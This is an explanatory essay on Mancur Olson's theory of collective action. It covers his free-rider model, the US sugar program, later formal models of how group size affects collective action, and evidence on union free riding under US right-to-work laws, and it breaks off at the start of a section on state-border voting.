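# Olson's logic of collective action and the evidence on large groups

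## Olson's argument about large groups

Collective action is what people do together to get something they all want, such as higher wages, a lower tax or the repeal of a law. A collective action problem exists when everyone in a group would gain from the result, yet each member has reason to leave the work and expense to the others. In the eighteenth century, David Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to put the burden on the rest. The standard modern statement of the problem is *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965), in which the American economist Mancur Olson claimed that large groups usually fail to organize for interests that all their members share, even when the members agree completely about what they want and how to get it.

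Most social scientists of the time assumed, contrary to Olson, that groups will pursue their common interests because individuals pursue their own. Marxists expected workers to act as a class because they would gain as a class. In American political science, Arthur Bentley and later David Truman built a "group theory" on the idea that people with a common interest form organizations to press it, and that these organizations limit one another's demands. Truman thought that even unorganized people had some protection, since politicians know that a group will organize if its interests are damaged badly enough.

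Olson agreed that members of a large group can share an interest, but he denied that they will therefore act to further it. He compared them to firms in a competitive market. Every firm in an industry would like a higher price, and the price would rise if they all cut their output. But one firm among thousands cannot move the price. If it alone cuts its output, it sells less at the same price, so every firm goes on producing and they all earn less than they could. The same problem arises when the firms lobby the government for a tariff. A firm that contributes to the lobby bears the whole cost of its contribution but adds almost nothing to the lobby's strength, and it would benefit from the tariff anyway if the others paid. It therefore has no more reason to contribute than to cut its output.

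Olson used the state to answer the possible objection that organizations run on loyalty and belief as well as on calculation. Governments can draw on patriotism, ideology and a common culture, and they supply law and order, which everybody needs. Yet he observed that no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions.

The firms and the citizens in these examples want a *collective good*. Once somebody provides such a good, nobody can feasibly withhold it from members of the group who did not contribute. Whether a good is collective depends on the group. A parade is a collective good for people whose windows overlook the street, but a private good for those who must buy seats in the stands. A tariff is a collective good for the industry it protects, and its repeal is a collective good for that industry's customers. *Free riding* is enjoying a collective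 good without helping to provide it.

### When one member will pay for everyone

Small groups sometimes escape the problem, and a little mathematics is enough to find out when. Olson's own illustration is a group of property owners who lobby for a tax rebate. Write T for the level of the good, here the rebate per dollar of assessed value. Write S_g for the "size" of the group, by which he meant how much the whole group gains from each unit of T; for the property owners it is the total assessed value of everything they own. The gain to the group is then V_g = S_g·T. Member i gets a fraction F_i of that gain, so his own gain, V_i, is

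V_i = F_i·S_g·T

The good has a total cost C, which rises with T. If member i buys it by himself, for everybody, his advantage A_i is

A_i = V_i − C

He has to decide how much to buy, if he buys any. He goes on raising T until one more unit would add as much to the cost as to his own gain, that is, until F_i·(dV_g/dT) = dC/dT, where dV_g/dT is what the group gains from one more unit and dC/dT is what that unit costs. He must also decide whether to buy any at all. It pays him to do so if V_i is greater than C at the level he has chosen, and dividing both sides by V_g gives Olson's condition:

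F_i > C/V_g

When some member's share of the gain is larger than the ratio of the total cost to the group's total gain, there is a presumption that the group will get its good. (It is only a presumption, because each of several such members might hold back in the hope that another will pay.)

Suppose the owners' property is worth $100 million and they want a rebate of one cent on the dollar. The rebate's value to the group, V_g, is $1 million. If the lobbying cost, C, is $150,000, then C/V_g is 0.15. A factory owner with a fifth of the property gains $200,000, so he will pay for the whole campaign if he has to. The owner of a $200,000 house gains only $2,000, so he will not pay for it himself.

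Even the factory owner buys less lobbying than is best for the group. The best level is where dV_g/dT equals dC/dT, so that another dollar of lobbying brings the members one dollar in total. He stops when another dollar would still bring the group five, because he receives only one of the five. The smaller owners add nothing, since each would have stopped even earlier. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it might explain why large countries pay so much of the cost of NATO. The only voluntary arrangement that avoids the shortfall is for members to split the cost of each additional unit in the same proportion as they share its benefit.

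A *privileged group*, in Olson's terms, is one in which at least one member satisfies the condition and would provide the good alone. In an *intermediate group*, no member gains enough to do this, but the group is small enough for members to notice whether each is contributing. If one member stops, the others' costs go up and they may stop too. He may foresee this and keep contributing, but Olson left the outcome open. A *latent group* is so large that no single member's contribution noticeably affects anyone else. Nobody reacts when a member gives nothing, so he has no reason to give.

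Olson argues that as a group grows, each member's fraction of the gain shrinks, and it becomes less likely that any small set of members gains enough to cover the cost together. A larger group also needs more organization before it can act, which brings the expense of finding people, bargaining with them and paying a staff. To get around these problems, one of Olson's critics proposed that an existing organization ask its members for pledges, on the understanding that it will provide the good only if nearly all of them sign. Olson replied that if the pledges need not be unanimous, each member can leave the signing to others, and if they must be unanimous, any member can hold out for a bribe.

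The inequality describes somebody who can buy the good outright. Most people who join a march or pay dues to a lobby cannot do that; they add a little to its chances. A more general *participation condition* covers them as well. A person takes part when

p × V_i + s > c

where p is the chance that this person's taking part changes the outcome, V_i is the value of the outcome to that person, s is any reward or penalty that depends on taking part, and c is the cost of taking part. Olson's case is the one in which the actor is sure to be decisive and pays the whole bill: put p = 1, s = 0 and c = C, and the condition becomes V_i > C. In a latent group p is close to zero, the first term all but disappears, and what remains is s > c. Olson came near to the general form in a footnote on utopian movements. If a person expects an infinite benefit from utopia, he wrote, then even a minuscule increase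 in its probability could be worth the cost of joining.

### The American sugar program

US sugar policy can illustrate both sides of the condition. The Department of Agriculture lends money to sugar processors and lets them repay in sugar, which puts a floor under the price. It also limits how much foreign sugar may enter at a low tariff and how much domestic processors may sell. In 2022, refined beet sugar cost 52.3 cents a pound wholesale in the United States, compared with a world price of 24.2 cents. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the research in *Sugar Program* (2023) and reported that sugar users lose between $2.5 billion and $3.5 billion a year, while producers gain between $1.4 billion and $2.7 billion. Those ranges are based on three studies published between 2000 and 2020, and the gap between US and world prices had widened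 since the first of them.

Suppose the sugar program costs 330 million consumers $3 billion a year, about $9 each, and a $10 million campaign would be certain to end it. The campaign's cost and certain success are assumptions made for the arithmetic. C/V_g is then $10 million divided by $3 billion, or 1/300, while one consumer's share, F_i, is 1/330,000,000. F_i falls short of C/V_g by a factor of about 1.1 million. Counting ten years of cheaper sugar instead of one would still leave it short by a factor of 110,000. A consumer could write to Congress instead of paying for a campaign, but if her letter had a one-in-a-million chance of changing the decision, it would be worth about a thousandth of a cent to her.

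Now suppose producers gain $2 billion and one of them gets a tenth of it. His F_i is 0.1, and C/V_g is $10 million over $2 billion, or 0.005, so he would spend the $10 million by himself to keep the program and come out $190 million ahead in the first year.

The tenth is also an assumption, and it is probably too high for a single farm. GAO counted about 14,000 sugar farms in 2022, and the largest 1 percent planted a quarter of the acreage. If the gain is proportional to acreage, those 140 farms get an average of about $3.6 million a year each. GAO's 1993 *Sugar Program* roughly agrees, reporting that some producers received millions of dollars in annual benefits. At $3.6 million a year, the average large farm could not profitably pay for the campaign alone, but three together could. There are even fewer processors. Only 13 received a sales allocation in fiscal 2022, and at least 11 of those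 were cooperatives or belonged to families or companies that also own sugar farms. Split evenly among the 13, $2 billion comes to $154 million each. The producers are therefore a privileged group if one counts processors and closer to an intermediate group if one counts farms, and either way they are far better placed than the consumers.

Some of the losers also lobby. Part of the $3 billion falls on food manufacturers, some of whom buy sugar in very large amounts. According to Food Business News' *GAO report cites deficiencies in US sugar policy*, the American Sugar Alliance, which represents producers, disputed the 2023 report, and the Sweetener Users Association, which represents food and beverage makers, welcomed it. Olson's argument would lead us to expect this, since the manufacturers have large shares of the loss, while the loss that reaches each final consumer is between $3 and $10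 a year.

The arithmetic shows that a consumer who understood the sugar program perfectly and disliked it would still have no financial reason to fight it. It does not prove that the program survives because consumers free ride. Producers say that they need protection from subsidized foreign sugar, and voters may agree with them.

### What holds large organizations together

Yet some large groups do have organizations, which Olson explained with *selective incentives*, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. These are the *s* in the participation condition. To work, an incentive must be worth more to the member than his share of the cost of the collective good.

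The plainest incentives are material. Some are compulsory, like taxes or the rule in many American states that every practising lawyer must belong to the state bar association. Olson thought most unions need this kind of compulsion to last. Other incentives are services for sale. His best example was the American Medical Association, in his day one of the most powerful lobbies in Washington. Doctors who belonged to their medical society got help against malpractice suits, including colleagues willing to testify for them. They also got journals. In one survey, 89 percent of Michigan doctors received the Association's *Journal*, and fewer than 30 percent read any medical literature other than that and the state society's journal. College professors had no comparable lobby. Olson thought this was because separate learned societies ran their scholarly journals and conferences, which left their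 political association with little to sell.

From such cases he drew the *by-product theory*. A large lobby supports itself through private services or compulsion, and lobbies with what is left over. The value of the service must exceed its cost by more than the political part of the dues, or members will buy it elsewhere. A fully competitive market would leave no such margin, as Olson recognized, so the organization usually needs some monopoly or legal privilege. The theory implies that membership is an unreliable measure of political support, because people who join for the insurance will stay for it even if the leaders take positions they dislike.

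Social incentives are the respect of friends and the threat of losing it. They are selective because a group can honour members who contribute and shun those who don't. But they depend on people knowing one another, and in a latent group most members are strangers. Olson allowed one important exception, the *federated group*, a large group made up of small units whose members know and can influence one another. If the central body does something useful for the units, they may press their own members to support it. Olson also thought propaganda in the mass media might create similar pressure among strangers, but somebody has to pay for it, and an unorganized group has no money.

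Olson accepted in principle that moral incentives such as guilt can mobilize a latent group, provided that only those who fail to contribute feel guilty. But he did not use moral incentives in any of his explanations, for three reasons. He argued that nobody can prove what moved a given person to act, so a theory that relies on moral motives may be impossible to test. He believed he could explain his cases without them. He also found moral explanations implausible for most pressure groups, because these groups want gains for themselves.

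Olson called groups with no incentives of any kind the "forgotten groups", who "suffer in silence". His examples were migrant farm workers, white-collar workers, taxpayers, consumers, and the many people who want peace or stable prices. He disagreed with Truman most sharply about these groups. Olson thought a very large group could suffer a serious loss, agree on the remedy and still do nothing, whereas a defender of Truman can always say that a group that did not organize was not seriously hurt.

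### What Olson conceded, and what he claimed

Olson's claims were narrower than is often supposed. He said that small groups may well act on their common interests, though they will usually do less than would be best for them. He granted that a large group could get a little of a collective good if the good were so cheap that one member would buy it regardless of how many others benefited. He thought such cases trivial in practice, but he refused to exclude them by definition because that would have made the theory a tautology. He also observed that people will make sacrifices too small to notice. For example, millions vote for a party they would never give money to. Samuel Johnson had similarly said that the English would vote to bring back the exiled Stuarts but would not pay twenty shillings to do it.

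Olson argued that a latent group would fail even if its members were unselfish, so long as they were rational, because a rational altruist does not make sacrifices that have no noticeable effect. Someone who did would look like a crank, like a man fighting a flood with a pail. This holds only if effects too small to notice count for nothing, but they can still matter to an altruist. In the example of the letter to Congress, one chance in a million of ending the sugar program is worth a thousandth of a cent to a writer who counts only her own $9. If she cares about everyone's $9 as much as her own, it is worth a millionth of $3 billion, or $3,000. For people like her, a large group raises the value of acting even as it lowers the chance of being decisive. Olson's argument is much stronger for people who mainly want the good for themselves.

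Olson conceded more about organizations without an economic purpose. The theory can be stretched to cover charities if a donor's feeling of moral worth counts as a private benefit, but then no possible behaviour would contradict it. Olson said the theory was not especially useful for charities or religious bodies. People who work for causes they know are lost directly contradict it. He recommended psychology for studying mass movements, which he associated with fanaticism and unstable countries.

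Three claims in the book need separate testing. The first, under-provision, is that people who contribute voluntarily and independently will supply less of a collective good than would be best for the group, because each gets only a fraction of the benefit from his own contribution. This applies to groups of every size unless the members have arranged to share additional costs in proportion to benefits.

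Olson also claimed that the shortfall grows with the size of the group. Whether it does depends on how costs and each member's gain change as people join, and later models reverse the result under some assumptions. This claim could be false even if groups do under-provide collective goods.

Olson's boldest claim is that a large group will not provide itself with a collective good at all without coercion or selective incentives. He called this "certain" for groups in which no individual contribution is perceptible. This claim could fail even if the other two held, if a very large group raised a good deal of money or effort for no private return but still fell short of the best amount. Testing it requires care because Olson's definition of selective incentives includes moral satisfaction, and an observer who assumes every volunteer gets enough of it will never find a counterexample. The incentive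 must therefore be something one can identify apart from the fact that people took part, such as a service, a penalty, a fee or the known opinion of a neighbour.

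## When a larger group does less and when it does more

Olson claimed that a group falls further short of its best result as it grows. This is easily confused with a different claim, that a larger group achieves less in total. Suppose a city ought to spend $100 million on parks and its volunteers raise $5 million, while a village ought to spend $60,000 and raises $50,000. The city falls much further short, but it still raises 100 times as much for parks as the village does.

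A small model separates the two claims. Each of n members chooses an amount of effort x, which imposes a burden of x²/2 on him, so each extra unit is more burdensome than the one before. A unit of effort produces a unit of the collective good. The good is *nonrival*, meaning that each unit is worth b to every member however many members there are. A member who thinks only of himself works until the burden of one more unit, x, equals its benefit to him, b. He therefore gives x = b, and the group produces nb in total. But a unit is worth nb to the group, so it would be best if everyone gave nb, for a total of n²b. If the group doubles in size, it produces twice as much, but the best total becomes four times as large.

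If the members must instead divide the benefit, as they would a fixed sum of money, a unit is worth b to the whole group and b/n to each member. Each member therefore gives b/n, and the total stays at b whatever the size of the group. The best total is nb. In both versions the group produces only 1/n of the best total, but a larger group does not produce less than a smaller one.

That changes if taking part has a fixed cost k, such as the time it takes to learn about the issue or travel to a meeting. When members divide the benefit, a member's own effort brings him (b/n)² and costs him half of that. This leaves him with (b/n)²/2, and he takes part only if this is at least k. Let b = 10 and k = 0.5. In a group of ten, each member is left with 0.5, which just covers the fixed cost. If one more person joins, each is left with 0.41, and all eleven stop taking part. With a nonrival good, each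 member would be left with 50 in a group of any size, so the fixed cost would deter nobody.

| Members | Nonrival good: produced | Nonrival good: best | Divided good: produced | Divided good: best | Divided good with fixed cost: produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 11 | 110 | 1,210 | 10 | 110 | 0 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |

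The model oversimplifies by assuming that every unit of the good is worth as much as the last, so its members give the same amount whatever the others do. In reality a tenth street lamp is worth less than the first, so people give less when others give more. Their contributions are then called *strategic substitutes*. In 1974 John Chamberlin found that, for a nonrival good in this case, each person gives less as the group grows but the total still rises, provided that a member cuts his own gift by less than one unit when the others give one more.

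### How steeply the cost of effort rises

Chamberlin's work left many scholars with a simple rule, that large groups do better when the good is nonrival and worse when members must divide it. The economists Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, showed that the rule also depends on the cost of effort. Replace x²/2 in the model with x^(1+α)/(1+α). The next unit of effort then costs x^α, and α measures how steeply this cost climbs. If the members divide the benefit, each gives (b/n)^(1/α), and the total is

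n^(1−1/α) · b^(1/α)

When α is 1, the total is again the same for every group size. When α is 2, a group four times as large produces twice as much, even though its members divide the benefit. When α is one half, a group four times as large produces a quarter as much, as Olson would have expected.

Esteban and Ray's own model is a contest in which each group's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, and α = 1 is again the break-even point. They also allowed prizes that are partly nonrival, like a tariff that every producer enjoys in full, and partly divided, like an extra billion dollars for Medicare. A larger group is then more likely to win if the nonrival part makes up at least 1 − α of what each member gets, which is half when α is one half. This condition becomes easier to meet as the group grows, because each member's share of the divided part shrinks while the nonrival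 part stays the same.

Esteban and Ray thought that each further contribution normally requires a greater sacrifice than the last. A day has only 24 hours, so each hour given to a cause displaces something more valuable, and people who cannot borrow freely face the same problem with money. From this they inferred that poor people, who lobby mostly with their time, should form broad groups, while wealthy people who lobby with money should form narrow ones. But Esteban and Ray also found that when members must divide the whole prize, those in a larger group end up with less per head, even if the group is more likely to win.

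In this model, a million people who each contribute one second of effort have a large combined effect, but it is hard to think of a political act that takes so little time. Pecorino and Temimi (2008), in *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*, therefore added a small fixed cost of taking part and found that large groups again fail to provide the good if it is sufficiently rival. This restores Olson's boldest prediction for goods that members must divide, but not for nonrival ones. A change in the law is often nonrival for the people it benefits.

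The American sugar program, for example, keeps sugar prices high. Cheaper sugar would save each consumer about $9 a year, whether there were 330 million consumers or 300. Under Olson's condition, a consumer would pay for a whole campaign to lower the price only if it cost less than her $9, however many other consumers there were. She does nothing because $9 is a small sum, and she would do nothing in a small group too.

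### The critical mass

In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, the sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988) argued that lobbying, such as a campaign for a tax loophole, may cost the same whether one company or a thousand will benefit. They called this *jointness of supply*. When this holds, they argued, larger groups should be more successful because they are more likely to contain a *critical mass*, a set of people with enough interest and money to provide the good.

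One of their examples is a computer centre that could join BITNET, an early international network, if a single user paid the whole fee out of his research funds. If one user in a hundred is willing and able to pay, a centre with 10 users has about a 10 percent chance of having such a user. With 100 users the chance is a little over 60 percent, and a centre with 1,000 is practically certain to have one.

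A larger group may need fewer contributors because it has more members who would give large amounts. Oliver and Marwell imagined a $125 software package and users who would give $5 each on average. If each would give exactly $5, it would take 25 of them to buy it. If a few would give much more than the average, a group of 100 could raise the money from its 15 most generous members, a group of 1,000 from 9, and a group of 10,000 from 7.

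These calculations treat what each person will give as fixed, so they leave out the reason for free riding. Ten users who could each pay for BITNET might all wait for one of the others to do it. But a group can still get a task done when its members are tempted to wait. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) analyzes a task that needs one volunteer. Members differ in how burdensome they would find it, and each knows only his own burden. As the group grows, each member becomes less willing to volunteer, but somebody is likely to find the task almost no burden, and the chance that at least one person does it approaches certainty. If burdens are spread evenly from zero to twice the benefit, that chance is about 77 percent in a group of ten and 99 percent in a group of a thousand.

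The members of a critical mass must also be able to find each other. Oliver and Marwell noted that if social ties were random, the ten people in a city who would each give six months to a campaign against nuclear weapons would probably never meet. But they thought ties are usually far from random, since rich people know other rich people and the residents threatened by a new expressway live along its route. Their conclusion is closer to Olson's than the title of their paper suggests. They agreed with him that large numbers of isolated people almost never act through tiny contributions. They rejected his view that the other beneficiaries hinder collective action, and they seem to be right whenever the cost of the good does not depend on how many people enjoy it.

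### When success needs many people

A strike needs many strikers, unlike a network connection, which one rich user can pay for. Battaglini and Palfrey's main model covers cases like the strike. If at least m of the n members act, every member gains v, including those who didn't act. If fewer than m act, those who did have wasted their effort. Each member's cost of acting is between 0 and 1, v is less than 1, and nobody knows anyone else's cost.

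A member's effort matters only if exactly m − 1 others act, so he acts if his cost is below v times the chance of that. This chance is at best around 1/√m, because the number of people who turn out varies by about √m. Only members with costs below roughly v/√m will act, and if costs are spread evenly, they make up a share v/√m of the group. The group needs a share m/n to act, so it can succeed only if m/n is at most about 1/√m, which limits m to about n^(2/3).

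The outcome therefore depends on how fast the required number of people grows with the group's size, n. If it grows more slowly than n^(2/3), a very large group is almost certain to succeed without any organization. For example, if the group becomes a thousand times larger, the required number must grow less than a hundredfold. If the required number grows faster than n^(2/3), as it does when a fixed percentage of the members must act, nobody acts once the group passes a certain size, because each member expects too few others to take part for his own effort to matter.

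Battaglini and Palfrey then added an organization that cannot pay or punish anyone. It asks who is willing to act, cancels the plan if fewer than m people volunteer, and otherwise picks m of the volunteers at random. Nobody wastes any effort, and everyone picked knows that the plan will fail without them. In one example, v is 0.8 and m is 0.2 × n^0.85, or about 18 people in a group of 200 and 500 in a group of 10,000. The chance of success without an organization is exactly zero in groups of 200 or more, but with one it is still above 20 percent beyond 10,000 members.

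This supports Olson's view that organization matters, and it shows that an organization can help even without selective incentives. But if the required number grows faster than n^(2/3), the organized group's chance of success also falls toward zero, though much more slowly. Battaglini and Palfrey concluded that a society of tens of millions needs coercion or taxes to provide such goods. And if an organization costs something per member to run, groups above a certain size won't form one, so their chance of success drops suddenly.

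These results depend on v being smaller than the highest cost. If the good is worth more to every member than acting could cost him, the organization can pick any m members at random and they will all comply, because each knows he is essential. Choosing who acts is then enough to ensure that the group always succeeds.

### Waiting for others to move

Free riding is only one reason not to take part. Suppose that a worker who joins a strike gains 4 if at least 30 people strike, because the employer settles with the strikers, and loses 6 if fewer do, because the employer fires them. If he keeps working, he gets nothing either way. He should strike if he thinks the chance that at least 29 others will join him is above 60 percent. This is an *assurance game*, in which each person prefers to take part provided that enough others do. Both a strike by everyone and no strike at all can be stable outcomes.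 Participation here is a *strategic complement*, which means that each person is more likely to take part when more others do.

The example depends on the settlement going only to strikers. If it covered the whole workforce, a worker who was confident that the others would strike would do best to keep working, and free riding would return. An assurance game therefore usually needs a reward, or protection in numbers, that only those who act receive.

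A larger group can help people who need assurance that others will act. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (2026) analyses calls to action among people who are safe only if enough of them act together. The expected turnout must exceed the number needed for protection, to allow for people who fail to follow through. If the excess is a share d of a group of n people, the chance of too small a turnout is at most e^(−2nd²). When d is 10 percent, this upper limit is about 14 percent for a group of 100 and about two in a billion for a group of 1,000. The bound holds only if people drop out more or less independently, and a rumour of arrests would keep many at home at once. Pessimism can also deter people from joining even when the calculated risk is small.

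Crowds add another complication, because people can see who has already joined. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a *threshold*, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. In his best-known example, 100 people stand in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would be willing to be second, and the riot would end with one rioter. The two crowds want almost the same things, so an observer who inferred their wishes from their behaviour would be badly wrong about at least one of them.

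A successful riot thus needs both enough low thresholds and the right sequence of thresholds. *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026) makes this point about finite crowds in general. If 100 people drew their thresholds at random from 0 to 99, the chance that all would riot would be less than 3 percent. For 1,000 people drawing from 0 to 999, it would be about 0.3 percent.

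The outcome in real crowds probably depends less on any one person's threshold than this suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior reduces that dependence, presumably because someone eventually acts on impulse and fills the gap. People also look ahead. In *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, Battaglini and Palfrey describe members who delay partly to free ride and partly to see whether their effort would be wasted, so a group that might have succeeded can fail because it started slowly.

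### People who count the gains of others

All these models assume that people care about their own gains. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan dropped that assumption in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007). They argued that the chance of casting the deciding vote falls roughly in proportion to the size of the electorate, so it can be written K/n, where K is larger in closer elections. Suppose the better candidate would bring each of the n people an average benefit of B, and a voter counts a stranger's dollar as worth a fraction a of her own. The gain to others is then worth a·n·B to her, and her vote is worth

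(K/n) × (a·n·B) = K·a·B

The n cancels, so the size of the electorate doesn't change what her vote is worth to her. Let K be 10, B be $50 and a be one tenth. In an electorate of one million, her chance of being decisive is 1 in 100,000 and the gain to others is worth $5 million to her, so her vote is worth $50. In an electorate of 100 million, the chance is 1 in 10 million and the gain is worth $500 million, so her vote is still worth $50. A voter who cared only about her own $50 gain would value her vote at a twentieth of a cent in the smaller electorate and a hundredth of that in the larger one.

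The cancellation holds only if the chance of being decisive falls no faster than 1/n. That assumption is reasonable when nobody can predict the result to within a few points. If a million voters were each known to have a 51 percent chance of preferring one candidate, the probability of a tie would be far below one in a trillion, and no plausible amount of altruism could make up for that. A contributor to the blog Crooked Timber (2005), who had long held the same view of voting, noted that it does not explain why people vote when one side is bound to win.

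The benefit per person must also hold steady as the group grows. If the group divides a fixed sum, the total gain does not rise with group size, so nothing offsets the falling chance that one person's action will decide the outcome. A person's concern for others may not grow in proportion to the group either. Someone who cares only about her town has no more reason to act when the nation grows. She must also be right about which outcome is better for other people, and in an election about half of the voters think she is wrong.

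The argument applies less neatly to protests and lobbying campaigns than to elections, because there is no known number of participants at which one more changes the result. But in Battaglini and Palfrey's model, too, if members value one another's gains, success becomes worth more to each of them as the group grows, and in a large enough group it is worth more than the highest cost anyone could face. Members would then be willing to act if they knew they were needed, and an organization without money or force could succeed by telling them so.

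## Unions in states where workers may decline to pay

A union contract raises pay for everyone it covers, so each worker would do best if the others paid for the union. Olson concluded that compulsory membership is "in most circumstances, indispensable to union survival". Researchers can test this claim in the United States, because some states let unions charge every worker they bargain for and others forbid it.

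Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, a union that wins majority support becomes the sole representative of everybody in the *bargaining unit*, the group of jobs that its contract will cover. It must represent members and non-members alike when it negotiates pay and handles complaints against the employer. The contract is therefore a collective good for the unit. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let each state decide whether unions and employers may agree to make all these workers pay the union. State laws that forbid such agreements are called *right-to-work laws*.

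The name "right to work" is a little misleading, since no union can force an American worker to become a full member. Where no right-to-work law applies, a worker who declines to join may still owe the union a fee for representing him. Where one applies, he can pay nothing and still get the raises the union negotiates and its help in a dispute, as The Century Foundation's *Proposed National Right to Work Law Is All About Undermining Workers Power* explains. State right-to-work laws do not cover railways and airlines, which come under a separate federal law.

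A worker's wage gain from union coverage is large compared with the dues. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median full-time worker outside a union earned $1,174 a week in 2025, or about $61,000 a year. The median union member earned $1,404 a week, but part of that difference reflects occupation, age and region. *Right-to-Work Laws, Unionization, and Wage Setting* (Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd, 2022) reports that studies adjusting for such differences typically find a gap of about 15 percent, which is about $9,200 a year for a worker on $61,000. If dues are $1,000 a year, a member gains $8,200 after paying them, while a non-member in the same bargaining unit keeps the full $9,200.

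Suppose also that the unit has 500 workers and that the raise is proportional to the money the union collects. One worker's $1,000 is a five-hundredth of the budget, so it adds about $18 to each worker's pay, including his own, or about $9,200 across the whole unit. But he would profit from paying only if the unit had nine workers or fewer.

The true gain may be smaller than 15 percent. John DiNardo and David Lee compared firms where unions narrowly won an election with firms where they narrowly lost, and found little difference in wages. But close elections may not be typical, since workers have less reason to vote for a union that cannot win them much. Unions may also raise wages outside the bargaining unit, because some non-union employers raise pay to discourage their workers from organizing. Those workers benefit without paying dues in any state, and Fortin and colleagues cite evidence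 that this effect on wages is about as large as the direct one.

### How many covered workers join

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts workers as represented by a union if they are members or if a union contract covers their jobs. Subtracting the members leaves the covered non-members, who are the closest thing in the official data to a count of free riders. The table below adds up the Bureau's 2025 figures separately for the 26 states with right-to-work laws and for the other 24 states and the District of Columbia. The count of 26 comes from *Right-to-Work Laws and Union Membership in the Public and Private Sectors* (Center for Economic and Policy Research, 2023).

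| 2025 | Right-to-work states | Other states and D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 69.7 million | 76.9 million |
| Represented by a union | 4.48 million (6.4%) | 12.01 million (15.6%) |
| Union members | 3.70 million (5.3%) | 10.97 million (14.3%) |
| Represented non-members | 0.78 million | 1.05 million |
| Non-members as a share of those represented | 17.4% | 8.7% |

In 2024, 17.8 percent of workers covered by a union contract in right-to-work states were not union members, compared with 8.6 percent in other states. Covered workers in right-to-work states were thus about twice as likely to stay out of the union, but more than four in five still belonged. The difference in free riding is probably larger, because some non-members in the other states pay the union a fee.

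States vary widely around these averages. In Nevada, which has a right-to-work law, only 9 percent of covered workers were non-members in 2025, about the same as in Ohio, which has no such law. In Utah, about half were non-members. The Bureau warns that its state figures come from few respondents and support only broad comparisons, but the shares in Nevada and Utah were each nearly the same in 2024 as in 2025.

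Some people object to calling these workers free riders. In *The myth of “free riders” in right-to-work states*, Shannon calls workers who must pay a union they do not want "compelled riders" and argues that unions choose to represent everyone in a unit when they could bargain for their members alone. A worker who thinks he could negotiate better pay for himself is not getting a free benefit when the union negotiates for him, so 17.4 percent probably overestimates free riding among covered workers.

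The figure also leaves out every workplace where a union failed, or never formed, because too few people would pay. Such cases could matter more than workers' decisions not to join in workplaces that have contracts. If covered workers in right-to-work states joined at the same rate as covered workers elsewhere, union membership would rise from 5.3 percent of employees to only 5.9 percent, compared with 14.3 percent in the other states. Nearly all of the gap exists because fewer workers in right-to-work states have a union contract.

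### What happened when states passed the laws

The laws don't explain this whole gap. Most right-to-work states passed their laws in the 1940s and 1950s, and many are in the South, where unions faced other obstacles. Farber (1983), in *Right-to-Work Laws and the Extent of Unionization*, found that unionization was lower in the South even after he controlled for the laws. He traced this to a shortage of union jobs relative to the number of workers who wanted them, which suggests that organizing was harder there for reasons unrelated to compulsory fees.

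One way around the problem is to look at changes within a state. A new law changes total union membership slowly because most members joined years earlier. Ellwood and Fine (1987) therefore studied the flow of newly organized workers in *The Impact of Right-to-Work Laws on Union Organizing*. Using union elections between 1951 and 1977, they found that organizing dropped sharply after a state passed a law and that the effect then faded. A temporary drop can still leave a lasting gap, because the workplaces that unions failed to organize in those years stay non-union. They estimated that the laws lowered the unionization rate by 5 to 10 percentage points in the long run. Henry Farber and three co-authors later re-examined the early laws with newer methods and found no significant effect.

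Five more states adopted the rule between 2011 and 2017: Indiana, Michigan, Wisconsin, West Virginia and Kentucky. Fortin and colleagues compared changes in these states with changes in states that never had such a law, using census surveys from 2007 to 2019. In the five years before adoption, union coverage followed the same trend in both groups. In the year of adoption, coverage in the adopting states fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to the comparison states, and after five years it was 4.0 points lower. The average fall over the years after adoption was 1.85 points, or 1.54 when they used only nearby industrial states for comparison.

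Much of this effect came from public employees in Wisconsin. Coverage fell by 6.2 points in the public sector of the adopting states but by only 0.8 points in the private sector. Wisconsin's Act 10, which took effect in 2011, ended compulsory fees for public employees, but it also restricted what their unions could bargain over and required them to win a yearly vote to stay certified. A worker who stops paying such a union may simply have decided that it can no longer do much for him. Without Wisconsin's public employees, the estimated effect was much smaller and often statistically insignificant, so Fortin and colleagues regard their main estimate as an upper bound. With only five adopting states, they also had trouble judging how precise the estimate was.

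Other studies of the same laws also found that union membership fell. Murphy (2023), in *What Are the Consequences of Right-to-Work for Union Membership?*, used surveys from 2000 to 2018 and found a significant fall in the five states, separate from other influences on unionization in those years. A report from the Illinois Economic Policy Institute (ILEPI 2023) put the fall in membership rates at 2 percentage points. The change of government that came with the laws complicates both results. Republicans won full control of Indiana, Michigan and Wisconsin in 2010 and passed the laws soon afterwards, and Act 10 shows that a legislature hostile to unions may restrict more than fees.

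Right-to-work laws also explain little of the long decline of American unions. CEPR's *Union Membership Stagnated in 2025* reports that private-sector membership fell from just under 12 million in 1983 to about 7.4 million in 2025. Since 2000, union coverage in most private industries has declined slowly, and at a similar pace in states that always had right-to-work laws, states that adopted them and states that never did. Something other than optional dues must have caused the decline in states where unions could still require fees.

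### Votes on either side of a state border

Unions also spend money on politics, which provides another collective good to their members and other workers. Under Olson's by-product theory, a union that loses dues should have less money left for politics.

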